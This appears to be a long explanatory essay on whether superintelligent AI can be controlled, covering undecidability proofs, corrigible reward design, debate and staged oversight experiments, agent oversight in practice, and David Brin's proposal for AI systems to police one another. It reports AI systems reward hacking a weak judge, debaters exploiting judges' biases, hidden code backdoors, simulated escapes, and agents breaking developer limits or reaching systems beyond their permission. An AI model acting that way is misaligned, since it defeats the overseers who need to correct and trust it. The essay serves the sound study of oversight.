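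Society could come to depend on AI in this way even if no AI were hostile. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a leading critic of the idea of superintelligence. By this account, even he foresees AI systems to which chief executives could hand most or all of a company's big decisions. They would keep the formal power to overrule the AI, but they might gradually lose the knowledge to use that power well.

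The practical argument depends on every one of its steps being true. To use invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that a superintelligence has the wrong goals, an 80% chance that such a system resists control, and an 80% chance that its resistance succeeds. People then lose control in about 51% of cases. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still be unsure of the conclusion, though the risk can be alarming without being certain.

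### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about machines' goals. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If there were one, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

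The proof about harm then takes four steps.

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm detector. It takes any program with its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless computation, such as a search for a number with some property. Build a new program that runs this computation in isolation and carries out a harmful act only if it finishes.
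3. The new program does harm exactly when the computation finishes. The detector's verdict on the program therefore reveals whether the computation finishes.
4. The same trick works for every computation, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there can be no perfect harm detector.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it since it was proposed in the eighteenth century. Certifying the program as safe would require proving the conjecture.

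To extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that the state of the world might supply it with any input. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would harm people and letting it act when it would not. On these terms, they call containment "incomputable".

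A related result, Rice's theorem, is that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. The Max Planck Society announced their result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond it. The text of the announcement makes the narrower claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

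### What the proof leaves open

A few weeks after the paper appeared, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) explained why the words "no single algorithm" matter so much. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, nobody can write a test that judges every program, but engineers often prove things about particular programs. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable AI would have little use for most of them.

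Alfonseca and colleagues used "busy beavers" to show how hard such questions are, but the example has since come to support CSER's point. A busy beaver is a tiny abstract machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. The case of machines with five internal states was still open in 2021 because nobody had proved that about forty of them run forever. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 and checked the proof by computer. No general method can identify every busy beaver, but patient work on the particular machines was enough to settle this case.

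Developers can also build a system so that its safety is easier to prove. Melo, Máximo and colleagues argued for this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), published in a journal in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They start with an AI that is certain to finish each task in a limited number of steps. A separate judge then checks every output and replaces any that breaks the rules with a harmless default. The combined system never produces an output that the judge rejects, whatever happens inside the AI. This guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and writing one that captures human values may be the hardest part. Melo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can fail if someone runs the system in a loop as an agent, because the judge checks single outputs and the loop might never end.

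A gatekeeper can be safe without classifying every program if it refuses whatever it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows that this works as long as there is a checkable list that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. Programmers already use several such arrangements, all of which have drawbacks.

| Arrangement | Price of the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Admit only programs that a verifier can prove safe, as some operating systems do for add-ons | Rejects some safe programs |
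| Require every program to arrive with its own proof | Excludes safe programs that nobody has proved safe |
| Limit running time, as the Ethereum network does | An always-correct check can take about as long as running the program |
| Block the forbidden operation when a program attempts it | Someone has to monitor every run |

The share of safe programs that a safe list rejects can rise quickly with complexity. Pérez-Acle tried the crudest safe list, which admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation, on complete sets of very simple machines. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

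The behaviour of a real computer is decidable in principle, but checking all its possible states is infeasible. The halting problem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has finite memory and must eventually stop or repeat itself. However, a machine with only 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

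How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether a program is designed to defeat its checker. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but running them for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle also tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them. Each program ran its checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The seven checkers that took less time than running the program to its limit failed every time.

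A superintelligence with the wrong goals might behave more like the second kind of program. The theorem does not show that any machine will try to defeat its overseers, but if one does, results from testing ordinary programs are a poor guide.

A proof can also cover the wrong property. Proving that a program never calls a particular operation does not prove that its plan for a hospital will hurt nobody. CSER accepts that complex systems can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small. They note that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app will not start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

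### AI monitors face the same limit

The proof applies to any checker, human or AI. If no procedure can detect harm in every program, then no AI or group of AIs can either. Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. Anyone who cites their theorem as an argument against human oversight must therefore accept that it also applies to AI systems regulating one another.

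According to Pérez-Acle's results, a checker that is always right needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. An AI monitor of similar size to those programs could meet that condition, unlike a small program. But in the worst case, it would still need about as long to check a program as the program takes to run.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a related limit, that a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot always match human reasoning. Here, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. Any such system will be unable to solve some problems that a person can easily solve, with a proof.

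A program could be written to misbehave only if a checker certifies it as safe. A checker that never makes mistakes cannot certify this program, because the program would then misbehave. The program therefore never misbehaves, and a person who trusts the checker can work this out even though the checker cannot certify it. Such cases may be rare in practice, but they rule out an AI monitor that never errs and can answer every question a person could.

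Any advantage AI monitors have must therefore be practical, such as speed, and people would lose it if the monitors sided with the system they were watching.

### Systems that change themselves

Most of these results concern a fixed program, but a superintelligence might rewrite itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every system whether its safety status will survive the next change. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

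The paper also considers a tower of AGIs in which each supervises the one below. It argues that any supervisor able to judge a general system must be general itself, so every level has the same problem and the top AGI has no supervisor. AI systems that regulate one another would have no top level, but each would be just as hard to certify.

The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem covers only rules of self-modification that turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Suppose a system may rewrite itself freely, except that every new version must run under the same time limit and the same output filter, which has been proved correct. Its behaviour can keep changing, but the guarantee holds for every version. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that the restriction makes the system less general. That may be true, but a slightly restricted system could still be far more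 capable than any person.

Nayebi's paper gives a formal result in favour of control. It describes a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has five rewards instead of one, for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The rewards are weighted so that doing the task well can never make up for defying the overseer. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, for example, the weights can be set so that acting without permission loses the agent 86 points, while lying, causing irreversible effects and doing the task well could together gain it at most 85.

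Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises this total always waits for a person's decision. If the agent learned the rewards imperfectly, its chance of failure stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors. The result answers part of the practical argument, because the agent's reason to stay switched on never outweighs its reason to defer.

The proof that such an agent benefits people also assumes a vigilant overseer, who switches the agent off whenever its plan can be expected to do more harm than good. An overseer who cannot understand the plan may be unable to do that. The design depends on rewards that measure truth and reversibility accurately, even in situations unlike those in training. Nayebi finds that if an attacker can modify the agent in any way they choose, no procedure can always decide whether the modified agent is safe, although a check over a fixed number of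 steps remains feasible.

### Is AI uncontrollable in principle?

Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader claim than any of these theorems. In the 2020 paper that collected definitions of the control problem, he concluded that the problem has no solution and that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. He considers safer AI insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of his later book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, says that he found no evidence that AI can be controlled safely and thinks nobody should develop it without proof.

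Parts of Yampolskiy's 2020 paper are less certain than its conclusion. He writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence", and he quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. In the book, as quoted by Courthouse News, Yampolskiy says that a proof either way "would be the most important proof ever", which suggests he doesn't think he already has one.

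*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey that Yampolskiy wrote with Mario Brcic, separates proven theorems from conjectures. It finds some of the theorems too narrow, or dependent on unstated assumptions that limit their use. It still concludes that a 100% guarantee of safety is unobtainable, partly because nobody knows the basic axioms of the physical world. This seems right, but nobody can fully guarantee the safety of bridges or aircraft either, and people do not call those uncontrollable.

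Yampolskiy's best reply is that superintelligence leaves no room for error. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If there is a 1% chance each year of a failure from which humanity cannot recover, the chance of avoiding one for a century is only about 37%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 90%. This is a strong argument for demanding very reliable control, and possibly for not building superintelligence until someone can provide it, but it does not show that such control is impossible.

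Yampolskiy also says that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, which would count directly against peer regulation. This is plausible if every AI has to be safe. But peer regulation assumes that some AIs may fail and the others will stop them, so the claim needs a separate argument in that case.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of the practical argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that human power comes from using tools and has little to do with raw intelligence. People today cross oceans in hours with much the same brains as ancestors who could not cross them at all. If a machine's power is separate from its ability, a very clever machine is not necessarily dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as calling superintelligence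 "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

One weakness in the comparison with chess is that the two players start with equal forces. A grandmaster with only a king and one pawn would lose to a competent amateur with all sixteen pieces. People would start with nearly all the factories, weapons, money and legal authority. A superintelligence would have to acquire power from them, and they would have a chance to notice at each step.

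Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and public adoption of those products. Each stage has its own delays, and a model's success on a test does not show that a product based on it is useful. People would therefore usually see how a system behaves in minor roles before trusting it with major ones.

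They also think the debate defines control too narrowly. Besides aligning a system's goals or having a person approve its actions, organisations can audit it, monitor it and install fail-safes. They can also give it only the access its job requires, which computer security experts call the principle of least privilege. On this account, people will stay in charge, and controlling AI will make up more and more of their work.

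A superintelligence could gain power because people hand it over. It would not need to seize a company if the chief executive already followed its advice. Its ability to earn money, write software and persuade people would also give it access to tools that others own. Least privilege, the practice of giving a system only the access its task requires, limits this only while organisations are willing to withhold access, and a firm that does so may lose business to a less cautious competitor.

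The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that a technology isn't necessarily ordinary just because its effects are gradual. AI could spread as slowly as electricity did and still differ from every earlier tool in being able to form its own plans. Slow adoption gives people time to build safeguards, but doesn't show that the safeguards will work against a system much cleverer than its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, say that their account of how people and AI will divide the work does not apply to superintelligence. They mainly respond to the idea of superintelligence by doubting that it makes sense, and anyone who thinks it does will find the rest of their case much less reassuring.

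Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that people wrongly expect machines to share human ambitions. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador say the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which made status and survival matter to social animals. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would have that urge only if someone built it in. LeCun has since proposed AI systems that plan their actions to meet a goal while obeying built-in guardrails.

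The point about evolution answers the idea that intelligent beings naturally want to rule, but it does not answer instrumental convergence, as Russell's coffee robot shows. The guardrails are a better answer, because they could give a system an overriding reason not to resist. But they would have to cover the situations that matter, and a capable planner may find actions that satisfy a guardrail's wording while defeating its purpose.

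LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy expects only one chance at the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, though he allows that people may get several attempts at easier ones. Trial and error would work if weaker systems failed in the same ways as stronger ones. But if a system behaved well only because it was still too weak to resist, engineers would have no failure to learn from.

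## Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

People often supervise others who know more than they do. A hospital board can dismiss a surgeon, and jurors with no training in accounting can decide a fraud case after hearing both sides. AI researchers hope to do something similar through scalable oversight, a set of methods by which a weaker judge, often with help from AI, supervises a stronger system. If these methods worked for superintelligence, the second premise of the argument for peer regulation would be false, because people could oversee a system without matching its ability. In experiments, help from AI has often improved a weaker judge's verdicts, but it has sometimes made no difference or made them worse.

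### When checking is easier than doing

Scalable oversight works best on tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. For example, someone testing whether 8,051 is prime by dividing it by each prime in turn will fail 22 times before finding that 83 divides it. But anyone told that 83 × 97 = 8,051 can confirm it with one multiplication, which proves that 8,051 is not prime regardless of who found the factors or what they wanted. A patient checker can likewise accept a longer proof that they could never have discovered, even from a source they distrust, if every step follows from earlier ones by agreed rules.

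Long-term plans are harder to check. If an AI proposes a thirty-year plan for rebuilding a country's electricity grid, an overseer can check its arithmetic and facts. But the plan's success depends on how prices, voters and neighbouring countries will respond, and forecasting that takes about as much skill as drawing up the plan. The worst flaw may be something the plan leaves out, which a line-by-line check would miss. The results would show whether the plan was good, but only after thirty years, when it would be too late to reject it.

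Many tasks fall between these two. A programmer can run software on test cases, which catches many faults but not all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts tasks that a computer can check automatically with "fuzzier" ones, such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. Much of what people would want from a superintelligence, including policy advice, is of the fuzzier kind.

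### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could check AI systems' answers by having the systems debate each other. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI, picks the winner. Each debater gains only by winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose one debater claims that a 10,000-line program works, and the judge cannot read it all. The other debater replies that the program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, and the judge now has to run only that one case.

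Whether a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system depends on whether true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Some theoretical work supports the idea that they are. Elasky and colleagues describe versions of debate, designed by Jonah Brown-Cohen and others, in which an honest debater needs only modest computing power and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. A harder problem is the obfuscated argument, which persuades the judge but is too tangled to evaluate. Newer designs try to reduce that risk.

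Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone who asks a chatbot for advice and then decides whether to accept it is in much the same position as the judge. In experiments where the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges do worse with consultancy than with debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

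In early tests, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, so some of the benefit may have come from the debaters finding the right passage. When the judge and debaters had the same information, the gains shrank or disappeared.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could correct people's existing beliefs. Their experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Judges picked one of two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no improvement. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting did better than a single judge, raising accuracy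 from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so individual judges beat guessing by less than eight percentage points after the debate. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its case, adding jargon, slipping in a fallacy or returning to an early framing of the evidence. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).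 The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary rhetoric. It is better evidence about what a debater might do after training, because a debater rewarded for winning will tend to learn whatever sways the judge, true or not.

### AI systems as weaker judges

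People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a system gives during training, so developers would like weaker AI systems to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate for such judges. With debate, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more encouraging. AI judges that imitated particular human personas were 78.5% accurate after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

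Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a critic (another copy of that model) agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairs, the critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

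In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

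If the pattern holds, a weaker judge benefits from a stronger critic only while the judge can check the flaws the critic points out. For example, a judge can run a program on an input that the critic says will break it, but may have no comparable test when the critic says that a thirty-year plan will fail.

Training puts more pressure on the judge than a single test does, because the stronger system can learn from thousands of verdicts. When a system learns to exploit errors in its scoring instead of getting better at the task, developers call it reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could measure when it was fooled.

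With no critic, the system's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Kenton and colleagues then had the same model play two roles, one writing solutions and the other criticising them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
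| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and known answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training went on. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so it helped train a system that outperformed it.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful explanation. They think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them. Researchers can manage this when they know the answers and can see the judge going wrong, but it would be harder to notice on tasks where nobody knows the answers.

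### Oversight in stages

If the gap between overseer and system is too large, designers could try to cross it in smaller steps. People would check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system would check a slightly stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

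They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players' ratings differ by *D* points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this is about 9%. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then had models play four games against one another and rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent trying to defeat oversight. From these ratings, they estimated how a model's skill in each role rises with its general ability.

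The table gives their estimates for a system 400 points above the first overseer, using whatever number of stages works best.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among a group of players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two systems argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
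| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate gives no reason to think that debate would protect people across such a gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. The rate is much higher than in the other games, but random play almost never wins those.

Splitting the ability gap into stages leaves a smaller gap at each stage, but every added stage is another chance to fail. Suppose that in an invented game, overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and each side's skill at the game rises point for point with its general ability. If the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, Engels and colleagues' formula gives these results.

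| Stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four stages work best in this case. If the overseer has a larger advantage, using several stages can turn a probable failure into a probable success. But Engels and colleagues find that a single stage appears best when the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, so breaking the problem into smaller steps does not always help.

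The balance between overseer and opponent also changes as models improve. In Mafia, detection improved faster than deception. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers much more than overseers. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

Engels and colleagues infer that, for much stronger systems, the chance of successful oversight usually falls further as the gap between overseer and system widens. They suggest that more realistic versions of the method could estimate the probability that a superintelligence escapes control. They also note that this risk adds up over repeated rounds of oversight, like the small yearly risk that worries Yampolskiy.

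The present estimates, including the 9.4% figure, are too rough to be cited as the chance of containing a real superintelligence. The models attacked only because a prompt told them to, and an AI narrator decided whether the fictional AI had escaped. The backdoors were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues also assume that the trends they measured continue in a straight line and that extra ability never stops helping either side.

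### When failures are shared

Staged oversight works only if every stage succeeds. If each of five stages has a 90% chance of success, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A stage that looks reliable on its own may therefore not be reliable enough for the whole process to work.

The stages may well share failures, since developers often build models in similar ways. This can raise the chain's average success rate. If all five stages fail in exactly the same tenth of cases, the chain succeeds 90% of the time, because the failures overlap instead of adding up. Shared failures have the opposite effect when separate checkers review the same answer, because later checkers tend to miss the same errors as the first.

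| Failures | Five stages all succeed | Three checkers all miss a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 72% | 5% |
| Fully shared | 90% | 10% |

Each stage or checker in the table fails 10% of the time. The averages for the chain are also misleading if the supervised system is trying to evade oversight. A shared blind spot is present on every attempt, so a system that finds it once can use it again, and no later stage will detect it.

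Flaws can compound from one stage to the next. An overseer might pass a system with a small flaw that makes it a slightly worse overseer of the next system. If the success rate fell over five stages from 90% to 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%, the whole chain would succeed only 32% of the time. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between stages could either compound errors or reduce them, but they leave it out of their calculation.

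*SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible jury of three AI judges drawn from five leading small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

### Oversight in daily use

Outside the laboratory, the simplest form of oversight is to ask a person before each action. This fails when an agent takes many small steps in a row, because no one can consider each one properly. People who see many harmless requests start to approve them without reading. In responses to a US government consultation, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identified this approval fatigue as a central weakness. Anthropic's measurements of real use suggest that oversight changes form as people gain experience. Experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupt them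 more often.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at monthly patterns, she may learn too late that the agent has offended a collaborator or revealed unpublished work.

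Baum and colleagues propose that she set limits before the agent starts. She might forbid it to send unpublished results outside her group and require it to ask her before answering a journalist. The agent works within these limits, and she reviews its records afterwards and revises the rules. They call this anticipatory oversight. She should still step in while the agent works, in situations the rules define in advance.

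Setting limits in advance avoids some of the problem of speed, since a person can spend a week on a rule that an agent will apply in a millisecond. But the rules may omit something important, the system may misinterpret them or fail to obey them, or the later review may miss what went wrong. Agents have already broken out of limits set by their developers, as OpenAI's did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

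Checking a system's actions afterwards is a poor substitute for limits that reliably constrain it. OpenAI discovered only after a delay that one of its agents had accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A working off switch does not help during such a delay, because nobody knows there is a reason to use it.

Legal oversight has similar trouble. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of supervising someone who acts on another's behalf, such as monitoring and incentives, may not work for agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is a poor fit for agents meant to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay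 fairly stable after release, but an agent's behaviour can change with its surroundings.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small case in which good results in one office did not show that AI oversight would work in another. Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine in its offices, where it lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better there. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same arrangement lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

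In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) add that there may be no single company that knows enough to supervise an agent. A bank that uses an agent may not know about weaknesses the agent's developer has found, and the developer may not know what the bank uses it for. They conclude that supervision after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage risk.

An overseer could try to catch problems earlier by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI has found that this reasoning is becoming harder for people to read. Reed and colleagues warn that even when it is readable, a model's explanation need not reflect the truth.

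### From present systems to superintelligence

In nearly all of these experiments, someone knew the right answer. Kenton and colleagues had solutions to their mathematics problems, and Liu and colleagues knew who had committed each crime. Researchers sometimes arrange this deliberately through a method called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task too hard for them and experts then check how well they did. If a superintelligence worked beyond the level of all human experts, nobody could do that final check. People might still test its forecasts against later events, or give it hard problems with easily checked answers, but success on those tests would not prove that its advice was sound on questions that can't be tested.

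For present systems, there is good evidence that a critic can help a weaker judge on some checkable tasks, and that this help can persist for a while during training. There is also good evidence that a debater can exploit judges' weaknesses. Applying either finding to a superintelligence is an extrapolation. Optimists have more than extrapolation to rely on, because some theoretical results on debate allow for a huge gap in computing power. But those results require questions that break down into steps the judge can check correctly, and the undecidability proof rules out a method that is right about every program.

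Staged oversight also makes it less clear who is in charge. People can check the first system directly, but they have to trust it to check the second, the second to check the third, and so on. At the last stage, an AI only slightly weaker than the superintelligence decides whether the superintelligence is safe. People would then already depend on one AI to restrain another of similar ability, and they could not judge for themselves whether it was doing so.

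## How would AI systems regulate one another?

Staged oversight eventually depends on AI systems to restrain one another, and David Brin would plan for this from the start. He proposes giving AI systems reasons to watch and report one another, much as opposing lawyers look for weaknesses in each other's cases. He explains in some detail how the systems would identify themselves and what they would gain from reporting misconduct, but he does not settle who would decide whether a report is true.

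### Brin's proposal

Brin set out the idea in a 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, and returned to it in a book, *AIlien Minds* (2026). The essay begins with three common pictures of advanced AI: a few companies or governments own it, it spreads everywhere in countless copies, or it merges into a single ruler like Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. Brin compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and thinks none offers a way to hold an AI accountable.

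He would instead encourage AI systems to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. If a program can copy itself freely, nobody can easily tell which copy did something wrong, and shutting one down leaves the others running. Equal strength matters because an AI far stronger than its rivals could ignore their complaints.

Each individual AI would need a registered name that others could check. Brin expects future AI systems to forge any identity that consists only of code, perhaps even one on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. He therefore proposes that, to be trusted, a highly capable AI would have to keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of computer hardware, though it could do most of its work elsewhere. Anyone dealing with the AI could query that hardware to confirm its identity, much as they would check a driving licence. A less capable AI would need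 a registered one to vouch for it.

Duncan Cairncross, commenting on Brin's blog, asked how an AI can be an individual if it does not run on its own hardware. The kernel gives the AI a fixed address, but this only partly answers the question. If an AI responded correctly from its registered machine while 500 unregistered copies ran in other data centres, the check would confirm that the kernel is genuine without revealing the copies.

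The individuals would then compete for rewards, above all for exposing misconduct by their peers. An AI whose report stopped something harmful might receive more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) suggests that, as a further reward, AI systems that grow while behaving well could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would also keep the competitors similar in size. He admits that this could be tricky.

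The last element is a boycott, in which people, companies and well-behaved AI systems would refuse to do business with any AI whose kernel they could not verify. An AI could lose its kernel through a legal ruling, or because the owner of the host computer disowned it. It would then have to find another trusted host, offer a better version of itself, or operate as an outlaw.

Brin expects a boycott to spread faster than legislation because it does not have to wait for a parliament to act. He also complains that regulation suffers from free riders, who gain by opting out while others comply, but a boycott has the same problem. If an unregistered AI offers the same service at half the price, some customers will be tempted to use it.

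### Why Brin expects it to outlast human regulators

A regulator has to notice a problem, win political support for a rule and then enforce it, all at human speed. Brin thinks AI systems will outpace this process. Rival AI systems could keep up because each new generation of AI would include systems that monitor the others.

He also sees an advantage in not having to define every offence beforehand. A clever enough AI could search a fixed set of rules for loopholes, as powerful people have always done. Rival AIs could denounce behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid, and as circumstances changed, people would help decide what counts as bad.

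When a cloud provider began offering Google's Gemini model on a server with no outside connection, Brin objected that isolating AI systems creates "incentives for escape". He argues from evolution that some would eventually avoid being shut down and become the ancestors of later systems. He wants to make life as a registered individual attractive enough that escape is not worth it.

Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, but at present developers choose which models to copy, and they can delete one that tries to escape. Brin's argument becomes stronger once escaped systems can copy themselves and pass on the traits that helped them escape. It then also applies to his own scheme, because an AI that prospered outside the registry would leave descendants.

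Citizenship may be one incentive for a superintelligence to take part. Brin suggests that AI systems could become citizens if they were separate individuals, since voting makes no sense for a program that can copy itself a million times before an election. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) also argues that AI systems will notice that open competition has produced far more wealth and invention than rule from the top. They may also wonder why people have found no sign of alien civilisations, and conclude that most of them stagnated under central control. He says he is addressing this argument to any AI that reads his blog.

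An AI could accept all of this and still prefer to be in charge, just as a dictator can know that democracies tend to be richer. Brin grants that AI rulers might persuade themselves that dominance is for the best.

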